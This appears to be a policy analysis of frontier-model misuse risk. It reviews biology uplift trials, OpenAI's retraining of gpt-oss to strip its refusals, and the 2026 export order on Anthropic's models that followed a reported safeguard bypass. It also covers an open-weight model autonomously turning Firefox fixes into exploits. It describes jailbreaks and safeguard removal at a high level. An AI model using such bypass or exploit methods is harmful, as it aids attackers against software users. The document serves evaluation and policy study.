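The effect is still large. On a test of virology problems, novices scored 5.1 per cent without AI and 27.7 per cent with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2 per cent. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets of questions for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts had at most half an hour for each question, which may have lowered their scores.

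### Why the two trials differ

Better models can't explain the difference, because people in both trials could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for at least part of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Chance probably doesn't explain all of it either, because a 3.4-fold improvement is above the range that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task.

The most important reason is probably that a model can do a written task by itself. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model working alone scored 49 per cent, while novices using AI scored 25 per cent. The novices would have done better by copying that model's answers, so a trial of this kind partly measures how willing people are to pass on a model's answers. In a laboratory, someone still has to carry out the procedure, and people learn much of that skill by watching and practising. Both groups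 in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

Novices also have trouble spotting a model's mistakes. On the laboratory task that needed the most planning, the models often gave wrong advice. People with AI asked for materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

The internet group in the laboratory may also have caught up through trial and error, since they had eight weeks and could see when something had failed and start again. People answering written questions don't get this feedback, and the scores of those without AI barely improved as they spent longer on a problem.

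One result from the computer trial suggests that much of a model's help lies in finding information. In a long virology exercise, all participants received the scientific paper that the task was based on. The advantage of AI disappeared, and participants scored 53 per cent with AI and 58 per cent without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this was because participants could read the paper instead of searching for the information. This evidence is weak because the exercise had other faults, including a missing part of the instructions.

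If these explanations are right, a model's lead on written tests should matter most for people who are already skilled at lab work but lack some specific knowledge. Neither trial tested such people, so a finding about beginners may understate how much a better model would help a trained biologist with bad intentions.

### What a trial can show

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift trials. Random assignment lets a researcher say that AI caused a difference, but only for the people, model and task in the trial. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route to a harm doesn't rule out uplift on routes that nobody studied. Another pointed out that people are getting better at using AI, so a trial repeated six months later could give a different result.

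That second point matters most for open-weight models. A trial before release measures what people can do with the model in its first weeks, but the weights may stay in use for years.

Trial results can also be distorted because companies sometimes update a model in the middle of a study, and people in the control group may use AI at home. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasional AI use, though excluding them did not change the conclusions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, warns that search engines now include AI, which makes it harder to keep a control group from using it. It also asks researchers to state the smallest effect their trial was large enough to detect. Without this information, readers cannot tell whether a company that reports "no significant uplift" ran a trial large enough to detect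 a meaningful effect.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a small pilot, argues that uplift studies should aim for rich descriptions of how people use the AI rather than for large samples, and that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for this purpose. These descriptions help show where a model misleads people, but a developer deciding whether to restrict a model also needs some idea of how large an effect the study could have missed.

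Planning trials fall somewhere between written questions and laboratory work. In the Amazon-led study *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had only public tools, some had an unreleased AI model, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

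No biological measure passed, although the experts judged the model's instruction to be as good as an expert's in 19 per cent of the biological cases. Good instruction evidently did not make the plans much better than those people wrote with a search engine. Only the radiological plans passed, and Amazon then added safeguards and retested the model before wider release. The demanding rule reduces false alarms but makes a real effect easier to miss. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

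### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Uplift trials are slow, and a developer about to publish a model's weights may want an answer sooner. OpenAI's August 2025 test of gpt-oss was quicker because the researchers tested only the model, without human volunteers.

They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars for computing, who could retrain an existing model but not build one from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss until it refused almost no unsafe requests, which did not make it less capable. For biology, they then trained it on specialist data and taught it to search the web more effectively. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking puzzles.

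OpenAI compared the result with a closed model, a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The o3 version stood in for what an attacker might get by evading o3's safeguards. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped run four more tests, which used DeepSeek R1 as the only open-weight model for comparison.

| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open-weight models |
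|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in written procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting real laboratory work | Lower | Significantly higher |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web search |

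In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The retrained model scored below o3 on professional hacking puzzles, and neither model completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most of the retrained model's failures came from poor planning and tool use, which a little more hacking training would not fix.

In the 2026 conference version, OpenAI concluded from these results that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited", for two reasons. First, even the retrained model was generally weaker than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" danger threshold, at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Second, on most of the biology tests, at least one model that people could already download scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

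### Does the conclusion follow?

The second step is stronger than it looks, because the test probably exaggerates how far gpt-oss was ahead of rival open-weight models. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not its rivals, and an attacker willing to spend a million dollars retraining gpt-oss could have spent it on Kimi K2 instead.

But "limited" depends on averaging across tests. On laboratory troubleshooting, gpt-oss was significantly better than the other open-weight models, even before the retraining. The troubleshooting test is also closer than the others to the problems novices had in the laboratory. If most attackers fail because they can't fix a failed experiment, a clear lead on that test matters more than near-ties on three others.

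The first step is weaker. On SecureBio's tests, the retrained model was about level with o3, so it may not have been far below the threshold. A month earlier, OpenAI had also decided to treat another product, ChatGPT Agent, as having reached that threshold in biology. And the researchers acknowledge that they measured risk only by test scores, although a model that is cheaper to run or makes fewer things up could be more dangerous at the same score.

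The laboratory trial fills part of this gap. Its AI group had o3 and several other models of similar strength, but was not significantly more likely to finish. The retrained gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall, so its lead of a few points over DeepSeek R1 seems unlikely to have made much difference to a beginner. OpenAI's conclusion therefore seems right for novices in August 2025. It remains untested for trained biologists and does not cover today's much stronger open-weight models. The researchers themselves warned that a series of such releases could add up to a high level of risk, which is the ratchet problem.

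The same results can also help judge a restriction. Suppose OpenAI had wanted to withhold o3 from everyone in August 2025 because of its biology skills. Once gpt-oss was out, a well-funded attacker could have built a model nearly as good on written tests, so withholding o3 would have denied that attacker very little.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data

A substitute is less worrying if it never learned the dangerous material. OpenAI tried a mild version of this with gpt-oss, filtering out hazardous biological text and roughly halving the data from several biology collections. To test whether the halving worked, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut. After they trained both models not to refuse, the two did about equally well on biology, so halving the data apparently had little effect.

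More thorough filtering of language models' training data looks more promising. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) suggests that filtering can be a key part of managing the risks of open-weight models, which fits the evidence mentioned earlier that it withstands retraining better than safeguards added after training. But the models in that study were weaker than other open-weight models of the time, so it is unclear how well filtering would work for larger and more capable ones.

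The results are more mixed for biological foundation models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences rather than text. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether an outsider could restore the missing ability. In some cases a short round of retraining that used little computing power was enough, because what the model learned about some viruses carried over to close relatives it had not been trained on. This learning carried over much less to more distant relatives, and in one case hardly at all, even after far more training.

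Wei and colleagues also tested how well the model could predict the effects of mutations. Retraining brought the filtered model close to a comparable model whose developers had not filtered their data. Even then, its predictions matched laboratory measurements only weakly, so the capability an attacker would recover this way may not be very useful yet. They also found some of the relevant information in the filtered model without any retraining.

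Filtering training data makes misuse harder in some cases but barely harder in others, and the developer's description of the data isn't enough to tell which. Before arguing that a filtered open-weight model is not a substitute, an official should have someone try to retrain it.

### When a company cannot rule out serious help

Companies have nonetheless become more worried about their own models. In 2025, several could not rule out that their models would give novices serious help. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help even "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The company added that ruling out the next level of danger might soon be difficult or impossible.

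A sceptic can reply that "cannot rule out" reflects the limits of the tests more than the abilities of the model. No test can prove that a model will never help anyone, so a company could use the phrase about almost any capable system. Much of the evidence comes from written questions, which critics have long said don't measure what matters. Researchers found no significant benefit from using AI when they tested novices in a real laboratory, and the planning trial found no material benefit in biology either.

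In response to this complaint, Jasper Götting of SecureBio argues that written tests are the best evidence anyone can get cheaply and repeat for each new model, and that in this field a missed danger does far more harm than a false alarm, the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* reports. Waiting for certainty from large trials therefore carries its own risk, which critics tend to leave out.

The sceptics are right that the phrase is weak evidence of danger, but the laboratory trial is also weak evidence of safety. It was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds, and the models it used are well over a year old. Because the worst outcome could be so bad, a developer has good reason to take precautions while the evidence is this thin.

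Restricting a model is useful only if the model helps novices more than the models they can already download. Even solid proof that a model helps novices would usually show only that it helps them more than a search engine does, which isn't enough to justify withholding it.

### The missing comparison

None of the trials described here compared people using a frontier model with people using the best open-weight model with its safeguards removed, and there doesn't seem to be any other published trial that did. All three trials compared people using AI with people using the internet, and the laboratory trial blocked every model except those of three American companies. Paskov and colleagues point out that older baselines are becoming unrealistic as open models improve, but researchers have been slow to change their control groups.

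Without such a trial, the evidence is indirect. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 52 models with 542 expert-written questions. The most cautious closed models refused almost all of the dangerous questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. SecureBio concludes that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available. Whether such capable open-weight models are available is an open question, because SecureBio relies on a lag of about four months in general ability, and nobody has shown that the lag in helping someone through laboratory work is the same.

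A direct trial could settle this for a particular model and type of user. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to withhold a new model because of its biology skills. It randomly assigns 1,500 novices to three groups of 500. The first has only the internet, the second also has the best open-weight model, retrained not to refuse requests and set up as well as the testers can, and the third has the internet and the new model without safeguards. Everyone works on the same harmless laboratory tasks. Before the trial, the developer decides that a restriction is justified only if the new model raises the success rate by at least 10 percentage points over the open-weight one.

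Here are three ways the trial could turn out.

| Outcome | Internet only | Open-weight model | New model | Gain over internet | Gain over open-weight model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 28% | 30% | 20 points | 2 points (−4 to 8) |
| B | 10% | 20% | 30% | 20 points | 10 points (5 to 15) |
| C | 10% | 12% | 30% | 20 points | 18 points (13 to 23) |

A conventional trial, with only the first and third groups, would show the same alarming 20-point gain in all three outcomes. The second group makes it possible to tell them apart. In outcome A, the whole interval is below 10 points, so withholding the model would keep little from novices who know about the open-weight one. In outcome C, the whole interval is above 10, so the restriction passes the developer's test. Outcome B is inconclusive, and the developer would have to run a bigger trial or decide on other grounds.

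Sample size also matters. With 77 people in each group, about as many as in the real laboratory trial, the interval in outcome A would run from −12 to 16 points, which is too wide to support a conclusion.

This trial would be easier to run well than the existing ones in two ways. Researchers can't hide from participants whether they are using AI, so expectations may affect the results, but they could give two models the same interface and not tell participants which one they were using. Cheating would also be less of a problem, because participants in the open-weight group couldn't use an unreleased model at home.

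The developer should also run the trial separately for people with laboratory training, because they may gain more from better answers. If the developer is considering filters instead of withholding the model, it could add a group that uses the filtered version.

The main obstacles are time and money. A trial of this size would need about ten times as many participants as the largest laboratory trial so far. Götting estimates that a well-designed uplift study would cost millions, and the next generation of models may arrive before anyone has analysed the results. Eight weeks of laboratory work would also take most of a three-month lag.

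Götting suggests that researchers record where a model helped people past a difficulty in a trial and where it failed to, then look for written tests that show the same pattern. If they found such tests, they could run them on each new model within days, so one expensive trial could support many cheap comparisons between closed and open-weight models. Researchers would need to check from time to time that the written tests still predicted laboratory results.

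Some results would also stay valid longer than others. If a trial showed that a new model adds a lot over the best open-weight one, the developer would need to repeat the comparison whenever a stronger open-weight model appeared. A finding that the new model adds very little would still hold for that model and type of user, because nobody can take the open-weight model back.

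## Cyber capability and the June 2026 order

Testers can compare models' hacking skills more easily than their skills in biology, because they can point two models at the same software and see which attacks work. A claim that a substitute exists should therefore be easier to check in cybersecurity. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its strongest models. Anthropic replied that other public models could do what had alarmed the officials.

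### Mythos for selected defenders

Anthropic had already restricted this technology once, when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. It believed that no earlier model could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help, and it expected others to follow. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, explain that the company released the model only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to give them a head start before attackers had anything similar.

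*AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched* reports that roughly 50 partners had used the model by 22 May. Fasano and colleagues put the total found at more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that work with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier public model, led to fixes for 22 security flaws in one Firefox release, while an early version of Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 in another.

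The better model explains only part of that twelvefold increase. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* also credits the developers' improved techniques for steering the models and filtering out false reports. Opus 4.6 might have found far more than 22 flaws with those techniques, and only a comparison of both models using them would show how much the restricted model added.

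The 10,000 figure also counts flaws found, and finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maker fixes it and users install the fix. Attackers might never have discovered some of these flaws.

### From the order to the return

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. Fable's safeguards were meant to stop the general public from using the hacking ability of the underlying Mythos model. The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June.

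According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Read literally, it also shut out the non-American staff of Britain's AISI, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone but left its older models running.

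On 26 June, Commerce sent a second letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that it exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. A group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure could then use Mythos 5 again. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. Both models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

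Commerce had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. It regularly sends such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power under the 2018 Act to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. The second is a rule against exports that risk reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give some support to the second ground, but sees no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

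The order also treated access to a hosted model as an export. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer never receives the software's technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

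At first the government didn't publish the order, its reasons, or its legal basis. By the end of June, lawyers could describe the legal grounds, but the technical case was still secret. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and officials had offered the company only verbal evidence. Outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had considered foreign progress, as the emerging-technology provision requires.

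### What worried the government

Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In Mayer Brown's more alarming account, which draws on press reports, an American company had warned senior officials that researchers could reach the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including writing exploits and finding zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker).

Anthropic had seen evidence only of a narrow bypass that worked for one kind of request. It said thousands of hours of testing had not found a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, although it expected somebody to find one eventually. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, adds that at least one security researcher who saw the underlying work disputed the word "jailbreak" and described the work as defensive research.

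Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Officials reportedly feared that the group would use distillation to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company.

If the report is true, it would explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users didn't need a bypass. It would also make the argument about substitutes less relevant, because even if GPT-5.5 can find the same flaws as Fable, its outputs might not be as useful for training a Chinese model.

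Some observers suspected a political motive. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) notes that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Either explanation could be right, but neither would settle whether the order reduced any risk.

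### Anthropic's substitute argument

Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of the bypass and found that it had identified a few minor flaws, all already known. Other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. Anthropic named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one model with the demonstrated ability and said that defenders used this ability every day.

It concluded that the finding did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard generally would stop the release of nearly all new frontier models.

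The argument is sound, within limits, because an attacker who can get the same flaws from GPT-5.5 simply by asking loses nothing when Fable becomes unavailable. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, and the demonstration wasn't public, but a group of cybersecurity experts also wrote to urge the government to reverse the order.

However, the argument covers only what the demonstration found. Officials could reasonably see the bypass as a weakness in the safeguards and ask what else an attacker could do with it. If the same technique also produced serious zero-days, GPT-5.5's ability to find a few minor known flaws would do little to reassure them.

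### Applying the export-control criteria

Part 768 probably gave Anthropic no legal right to have Commerce consider a substitute, because Commerce had relied on its emerging-technology power and a rule about military-intelligence users rather than an ordinary national-security listing. A claim would also have been too slow, since the restriction ended after 19 days and BIS took almost eight weeks just to open its assessment of the etching machines.

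The four criteria are still useful for comparing the candidates. These include GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released on 16 June, four days after the order.

| Criterion | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Available-in-fact | Yes, to foreigners whom OpenAI serves | Yes, from 16 June |
| Non-US source | No | Yes |
| Sufficient quantity | Yes, while OpenAI keeps serving them | Probably, for anyone who can rent the hardware |
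| Comparable quality: the flaws in the demonstration | Yes, by Anthropic's account | Plausible, but unproven |
| Comparable quality: everything Mythos 5 can do | Disputed | No |

GPT-5.5 fails the second criterion because OpenAI is American. That criterion makes more sense here than it did for Ergo, because Commerce could have sent OpenAI the same letter. OpenAI limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

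But Commerce left GPT-5.5 available, so foreign attackers could still use it. GPT-5.5 therefore belonged in the baseline when officials judged the marginal risk of leaving Fable 5 available.

GLM-5.2 is foreign, and nobody can withdraw it. CAISI found that its hacking ability is similar to that of Opus 4.6, the model behind Mozilla's 22 fixes, and that its safeguards allow it to help develop exploits. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that by late June, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak it for hacking. So while Fable was unavailable, attackers gained a permissive foreign model that was good enough for a lot of hacking but well short of Mythos.

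### One result or the whole ability

Anthropic did not claim in its statement that GPT-5.5 could do everything Mythos 5 could. That claim would have been much harder to prove, and the evidence for it is mixed.

Anthropic had found that its public models, with their safeguards off, could turn security fixes into working exploits, though fewer than Mythos Preview could. GPT-5.5, however, was part of the April jump in hacking ability that AISI recorded. During the shutdown, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's model for security work, outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. The security firm Aisle claimed that its system beat Mythos in several tests.

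These results matter most to a defender who has lost access to Mythos and wants a replacement. Attackers had a harder time getting comparable help. In August, Epoch AI wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting the highest level of hacking ability through access programmes and limits on their public models, and that no open-weight model had reached that level yet.

Officials could have settled most of the dispute by giving a set of hacking tasks that few models below the level of Mythos can complete to both Fable 5, with the bypass in use, and the public version of GPT-5.5. If Fable did no better, Anthropic's argument would apply to the wider ability that the bypass exposed, as well as to the few flaws in the demonstration. If Fable completed many tasks that GPT-5.5 failed, the minor flaws were a poor guide to the danger. CAISI already tests models with their safeguards removed, so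 the government had people who could run this test.

According to Hoefer, the government lacked a published standard linking test results to restrictions. Hoefer describes two standards it might adopt. Under the first, the marginal-risk approach, it would restrict a model only if the model gave adversaries something they couldn't get elsewhere. Under the second, a sensitive capability would be enough to justify restricting a model, whatever else was available. Anthropic's defence depends on the first standard, and it's unclear which one Commerce was applying.

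Hoefer thinks critics underrate the second approach, because nobody can recall a capability once it has spread and waiting for proof could mean acting too late. That argument is weaker for a hosted model, which its developer can switch off, as Anthropic did the same evening. Attackers would still keep any flaws they had found and any outputs they had saved for distillation.

A suspension of a few days while CAISI ran the comparison would have been easy to defend. The suspension lasted nineteen days without a published reason, which is harder to justify, particularly since defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for the first two weeks. Mayer Brown suggests Commerce could instead publish a control with technical thresholds, so that every developer knows what would trigger it.

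### GLM-5.3 and the Firefox fixes

By the autumn, an open-weight model could do part of what Anthropic had reserved for defenders in April. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports Epoch AI's tests of GLM-5.3 in the "patch gap", the time between when a security fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so a fix appears in the source code before the update ships. Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements, but someone who understands the code may recognise what they repair and attack people who still have the old version.

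That used to take expertise and time. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 needed little help. The researchers gave it a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version came out. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped and to create a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. The model then worked alone.

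GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards stopped it, although the researchers had described the task as a security exercise.

The attack would cost a beginner more than the $1,000 figure suggests. The researchers spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. They spent about as much again on similar attacks against Google's Chrome browser, all of which failed. They caution that such attacks might succeed with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model.

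In a separate test by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but the leading closed models did better.

GLM-5.3's six out of six is not directly comparable to Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview, which built working exploits for 8 of 18 Firefox fixes, because the tests measured different things. GLM-5.3 could choose whichever unshipped fix looked most useful and only had to steal a file. Anthropic counted how many of the 18 fixes Mythos Preview turned into an exploit that ran the attacker's own code. Mythos Preview also built full attacks from 8 of 21 Windows fixes, without the source code that GLM-5.3 had for Firefox.

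The study provides little evidence about what attackers could do during the June restriction, because the weights of GLM-5.3 came out about two months after Fable and Mythos returned. It does show that the head start defenders got from early access was temporary, which is consistent with the measured cyber lag of several months.

The study also complicates the results of Project Glasswing, because when a defender uses Mythos to find a flaw and publishes the fix, the fix gives an attacker with GLM-5.3 a clue about where to look. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they can ship them and to release updates faster. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

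### Known flaws and new ones

Many tests of a possible substitute use known flaws. One of them, CyberGym, doesn't measure the discovery of new flaws, as noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out. Models with similar CyberGym scores can also differ widely in their ability to build a working attack. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym and Mythos 5 scored 83.8, according to figures from Z.ai in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78.

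The same problem would affect an attempt to reproduce a restricted model's findings with an open-weight one. If testers give the open-weight model only the faulty code and it spots the flaw, they have shown that it can recognise the flaw, but not that it could find it among all the code that has nothing wrong with it. The model's training data may also have included a description of the flaw.

A hypothetical example shows why the search matters. A program has 10,000 functions, or small units of code, and 10 of them contain a serious flaw. Two models each recognise nine of the ten flawed functions, so they score the same on a test of known flaws. But the weaker model also raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the sound functions, and the stronger one on only 0.1 per cent. Across the whole program, the weaker model reports about 500 false alarms along with nine real flaws, while the stronger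 one reports about ten false alarms with its nine. An attacker can check some reports automatically, for instance by seeing whether the program crashes, but 500 checks take far more work than ten, and some flaws don't cause a crash.

The flaws in the demonstration were already known, so Anthropic's comparison showing that GPT-5.5 could find them is little evidence of how it would compare with Mythos in unexplored code. The demonstration is also limited as evidence for the government's position, because finding a few known flaws doesn't show that the bypass would let anyone discover new ones.

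The Firefox study falls in between. The published fixes showed GLM-5.3 where to look, which removed much of the work of discovery. But its attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October. GLM-5.3 apparently found this flaw itself, since KIberblick reports that the model chose both the flaws and how to combine them. So GLM-5.3 can probably discover some new flaws, but a single example doesn't show how often.

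Counts of new flaws are also hard to compare. In November, OpenAI said that its closed model GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*). Mythos Preview had found 271, but Mozilla had already used Mythos to help fix flaws in the browser before GPT-6 Cyber searched it. Nobody knows how many flaws remain, so the share that either model finds is also unknown.

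A fairer test would give the restricted model and its proposed open-weight substitute the same current version of a program and the same budget, then ask the program's maintainers to confirm what each one found. If the open-weight model found most of the serious flaws that the restricted model did, it would be a substitute for that model in finding flaws. The testers would have to keep the findings private until users had the fixes, or they would create the kind of patch gap that GLM-5.3 exploited.

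## What a delay is worth

Project Glasswing gave selected defenders a head start of several months, while everyone else had to wait. Whether a delay like that is worthwhile depends on how many successful attacks it prevents and what is lost by waiting.

### Harms avoided during the lag

A restriction prevents harm directly only if attackers would do worse without the restricted model. The expected number of harms avoided is

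attempts per year × lag in years × (success rate with the frontier model − success rate with the best substitute) × share of attempts stopped

An attempt counts as stopped if the restriction forces the attacker to use the substitute instead.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Criminal groups make 20 attempts a year to shut down hospital networks. They succeed 3 per cent of the time with the frontier model and 2 per cent with the best substitute. An equally good open-weight model arrives after four months. Until then the restriction stops 75 per cent of attempts, and the other attackers get in through jailbreaks or stolen accounts. The restriction avoids

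20 × 4/12 × 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.05

shutdowns. In other words, it would take about twenty such restrictions to prevent one shutdown.

| Case | Lag | Success with frontier model | Success with substitute | Harms avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 months | 3% | 2% | 0.05 |
| Longer lag | 7 months | 3% | 2% | 0.0875 |
| Better substitute | 4 months | 3% | 2.9% | 0.005 |

AISI puts the lag for cyber skills at four to seven months. Going from the low end of that range to the high end raises the benefit of a delay by three quarters, whereas a slightly better substitute removes nine tenths of that benefit. A developer with limited time for testing should therefore spend most of it comparing what attackers can do with each model, and less on refining its estimate of the lag.

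It should also do the calculation separately for each type of attacker. Suppose 5 of the 20 attempts come from novices who have never heard of the open-weight model and would succeed only 0.5 per cent of the time without the frontier model. The restriction would prevent about 0.03 shutdowns from the novices' attempts and 0.04 from the other 15. The novices make a quarter of the attempts but account for almost half of the benefit.

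### Preparation time

Defenders can also use the delay to get ready. Suppose that by the time the open-weight equivalent appears, hospitals have fixed enough flaws to cut its success rate from 3 per cent to 2 per cent, and that they benefit from this for two years. That avoids

20 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.4

shutdowns, eight times the direct effect. The 75 per cent drops out because better defences work against all attackers, including those who got around the restriction.

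The two years should include only the time hospitals would otherwise have lacked the improvement. If the developer had released the model to everyone on the first day, hospitals could have started using it for defence that day and might have finished in the same four months. The restriction would then have spared them four dangerous months, which the direct effect already counts, and preparation would add nothing. If an open release would have delayed the work by six months because security staff were busy dealing with attacks, preparation would be worth 0.1 shutdowns. It would be worth the full 0.4 only if hospitals would otherwise have lacked the improvement for two years.

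That is possible. A hacker who breaks in before a fix arrives can leave a hidden way back in, which the fix doesn't close. But it is a strong assumption, and anyone who justifies a restriction by the time it gives defenders to prepare should explain why defenders would have been so much slower without the restriction.

Defenders also need access to the model, and they need to act on what they learn. If a developer withholds a model from everyone, hospitals get a warning but no new tool for finding flaws in their own systems.

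### What defenders did with early access

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared large American technology firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the firms without it, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws.

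The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change, but the share exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds because more flaws were disclosed. So the study is good evidence that firms with access found and fixed more flaws, and weaker evidence that they became safer. It also can't show how a public release would have gone, since that would have given the model to the Chinese and Russian firms and to attackers as well.

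Some of the benefit seems to have reached firms outside the programme. Independent researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws, reported about half as many in the code of firms with access and more in the code of other firms.

The volunteers who maintain open-source software have had a harder time. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May 2026 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of fixes for 97. By 2 November, the totals were 5,087 and 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The share with a known fix had doubled to 12 per cent, but the number without one had tripled to almost 4,500. Maintainers were fixing about 100 a month. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the reports they already have, although some will turn out to be false alarms.

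Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic also counts fixes that maintainers released without an announcement, which may explain its higher figure. Garrity complains that sorting real flaws from false ones is shifting to the volunteers the project promised to help. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool cURL, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

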